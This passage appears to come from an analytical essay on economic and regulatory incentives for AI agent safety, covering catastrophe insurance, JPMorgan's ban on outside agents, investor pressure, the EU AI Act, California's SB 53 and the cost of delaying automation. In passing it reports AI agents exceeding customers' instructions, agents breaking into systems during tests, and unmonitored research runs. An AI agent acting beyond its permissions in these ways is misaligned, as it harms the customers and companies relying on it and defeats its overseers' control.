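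Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. Trout puts the spare capital of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for hurricanes and other losses. He expects them to charge more than 10% of the sum insured for catastrophic AI risks, if they offer cover at all. At that price, $100 million of cover would cost over $10 million a year, compared with $50,000 to $500,000 for typical cyber insurance.

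Trout thinks insurance could still do the most good against rare disasters that hurt strangers, because customers and courts do the least to prevent them. He wants governments to make a few leading developers buy catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. That insurer would profit from its own safety research because it would have no competitors to copy it. The rules would also have to stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary, since that would add no independent scrutiny.

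A broad requirement for cheap insurance would probably achieve less. Insurers would compete for many small customers and learn about risks from claims instead of inspections. This is a serious weakness for everyday agents, because their adopters are small customers. The reports on the new policies and exclusions also give no example of a firm that reduced an agent's autonomy to get insurance.

### Do customers punish unsafe developers?

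In October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts because "you don't want rogue agents". *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) connects the decision to the summer's security incidents. Axios also reported that some agents had appeared to exceed customers' instructions, although Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). The bank may also have a commercial motive, since an outside agent could come between it and its customers.

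The ban is awkward for Meta, which had launched an agent called Muse in September and promoted its financial features. Meta is now developing a standard that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. The prospect of losing access gave Meta a commercial reason to build this safeguard.

It also shows that one developer's incidents can cause another to lose business. Trout considers this shared reputation one of the industry's problems, because a developer that prevents a disaster pays the full cost of prevention while its rivals get much of the benefit.

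Some financial firms give agents only limited access. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to outside AI assistants in August, but customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Companies in the VentureBeat surveys also became warier of unreviewed changes over the summer.

The incidents do not seem to have lost the responsible developers many sales. Codex grew quickly after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had to turn away new Pro subscribers in September. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when it disclosed its four break-ins, but price cuts and stronger rivals explain the slowdown at least as well. Still, sales might have grown faster without the incidents, and large customers can take months to change suppliers.

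Anthropic's clearest loss of business came from being more cautious than a customer wanted. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that the dispute, which is still in court, could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

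Investors can push firms toward wider or narrower margins. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that agent failures are a real investment risk because they can lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust. He added that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. But he advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor who follows this advice might sell after either an accident or a delay.

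### What governments require

Most of the rules for developers concern catastrophic risk.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on everyday agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2 | Mostly indirect, because the strictest duties concern large-scale risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Will require human oversight in certain fields |
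| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Very little |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with outside auditors due by December 31 | Unclear until minimum standards appear |

The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

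Developers can follow an EU code of practice to help show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these developers must decide who is responsible for managing large-scale risks and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. This rule matters when returns are weak, because a developer short of money might be tempted to cut its safety team's budget.

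Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over their agents' break-ins. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the tests involved because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

The Act's rules for high-risk uses will affect everyday work more directly. They cover fields such as hiring and credit, so they could apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to most coding agents. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline by 16 months without changing the duties. The delay gives adopters in these fields more time to prepare and puts them under less legal pressure in the meantime to keep a person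 in charge.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that breaks its own policy risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic now earns that much in about eight minutes, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguer policies that promise less, because those are harder to break.

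Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check. They could still find gaps like OpenAI's unmonitored research runs if the companies give them enough access.

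Regulators can change a company's decisions. After California's freeway ban, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too. But California's regulators could see cars driving into construction zones, while regulators rarely see what an agent does inside a company. For now, the checks on everyday agents come mainly from the companies that adopt them, and from the customers and courts that can make those companies pay.

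### The cost of waiting

Wider margins also delay useful automation, which sometimes makes people less safe. If Waymo is right that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, a rule that left half of their miles to human drivers would have led to about 420 more injury crashes.

Delaying a switch to an agent can also increase harm in office work. Suppose people do 1,000 tasks a day and cause harm in 1 of every 1,000, while an agent would probably cause harm in 1 of every 5,000. If the firm tests the agent for 30 days while people keep doing the work, it can expect 24 more tasks to cause harm than if it had switched at once.

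That calculation assumes the agent is as good as it seems. If it actually causes harm in 1 of every 100 tasks, switching at once would bring 10 harms a day instead of one. With these numbers, testing first is safer if the chance of this is above about 8%. A firm that can spot and undo mistakes quickly could reasonably accept a higher chance, because it would soon switch back. The argument for switching at once is much weaker when one mistake could be severe and irreversible.

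Delaying a model can also keep customers on one that behaves worse. While OpenAI held back Astra, customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved much worse in the tests that imitated the Hugging Face breach. But Astra is good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards, so the delay may well have been right.

Governments face a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can expose people to serious harm. They also say that failures erode trust and slow adoption. For example, JPMorgan's customers may now wait longer for a useful financial agent because other companies' agents got out of control.
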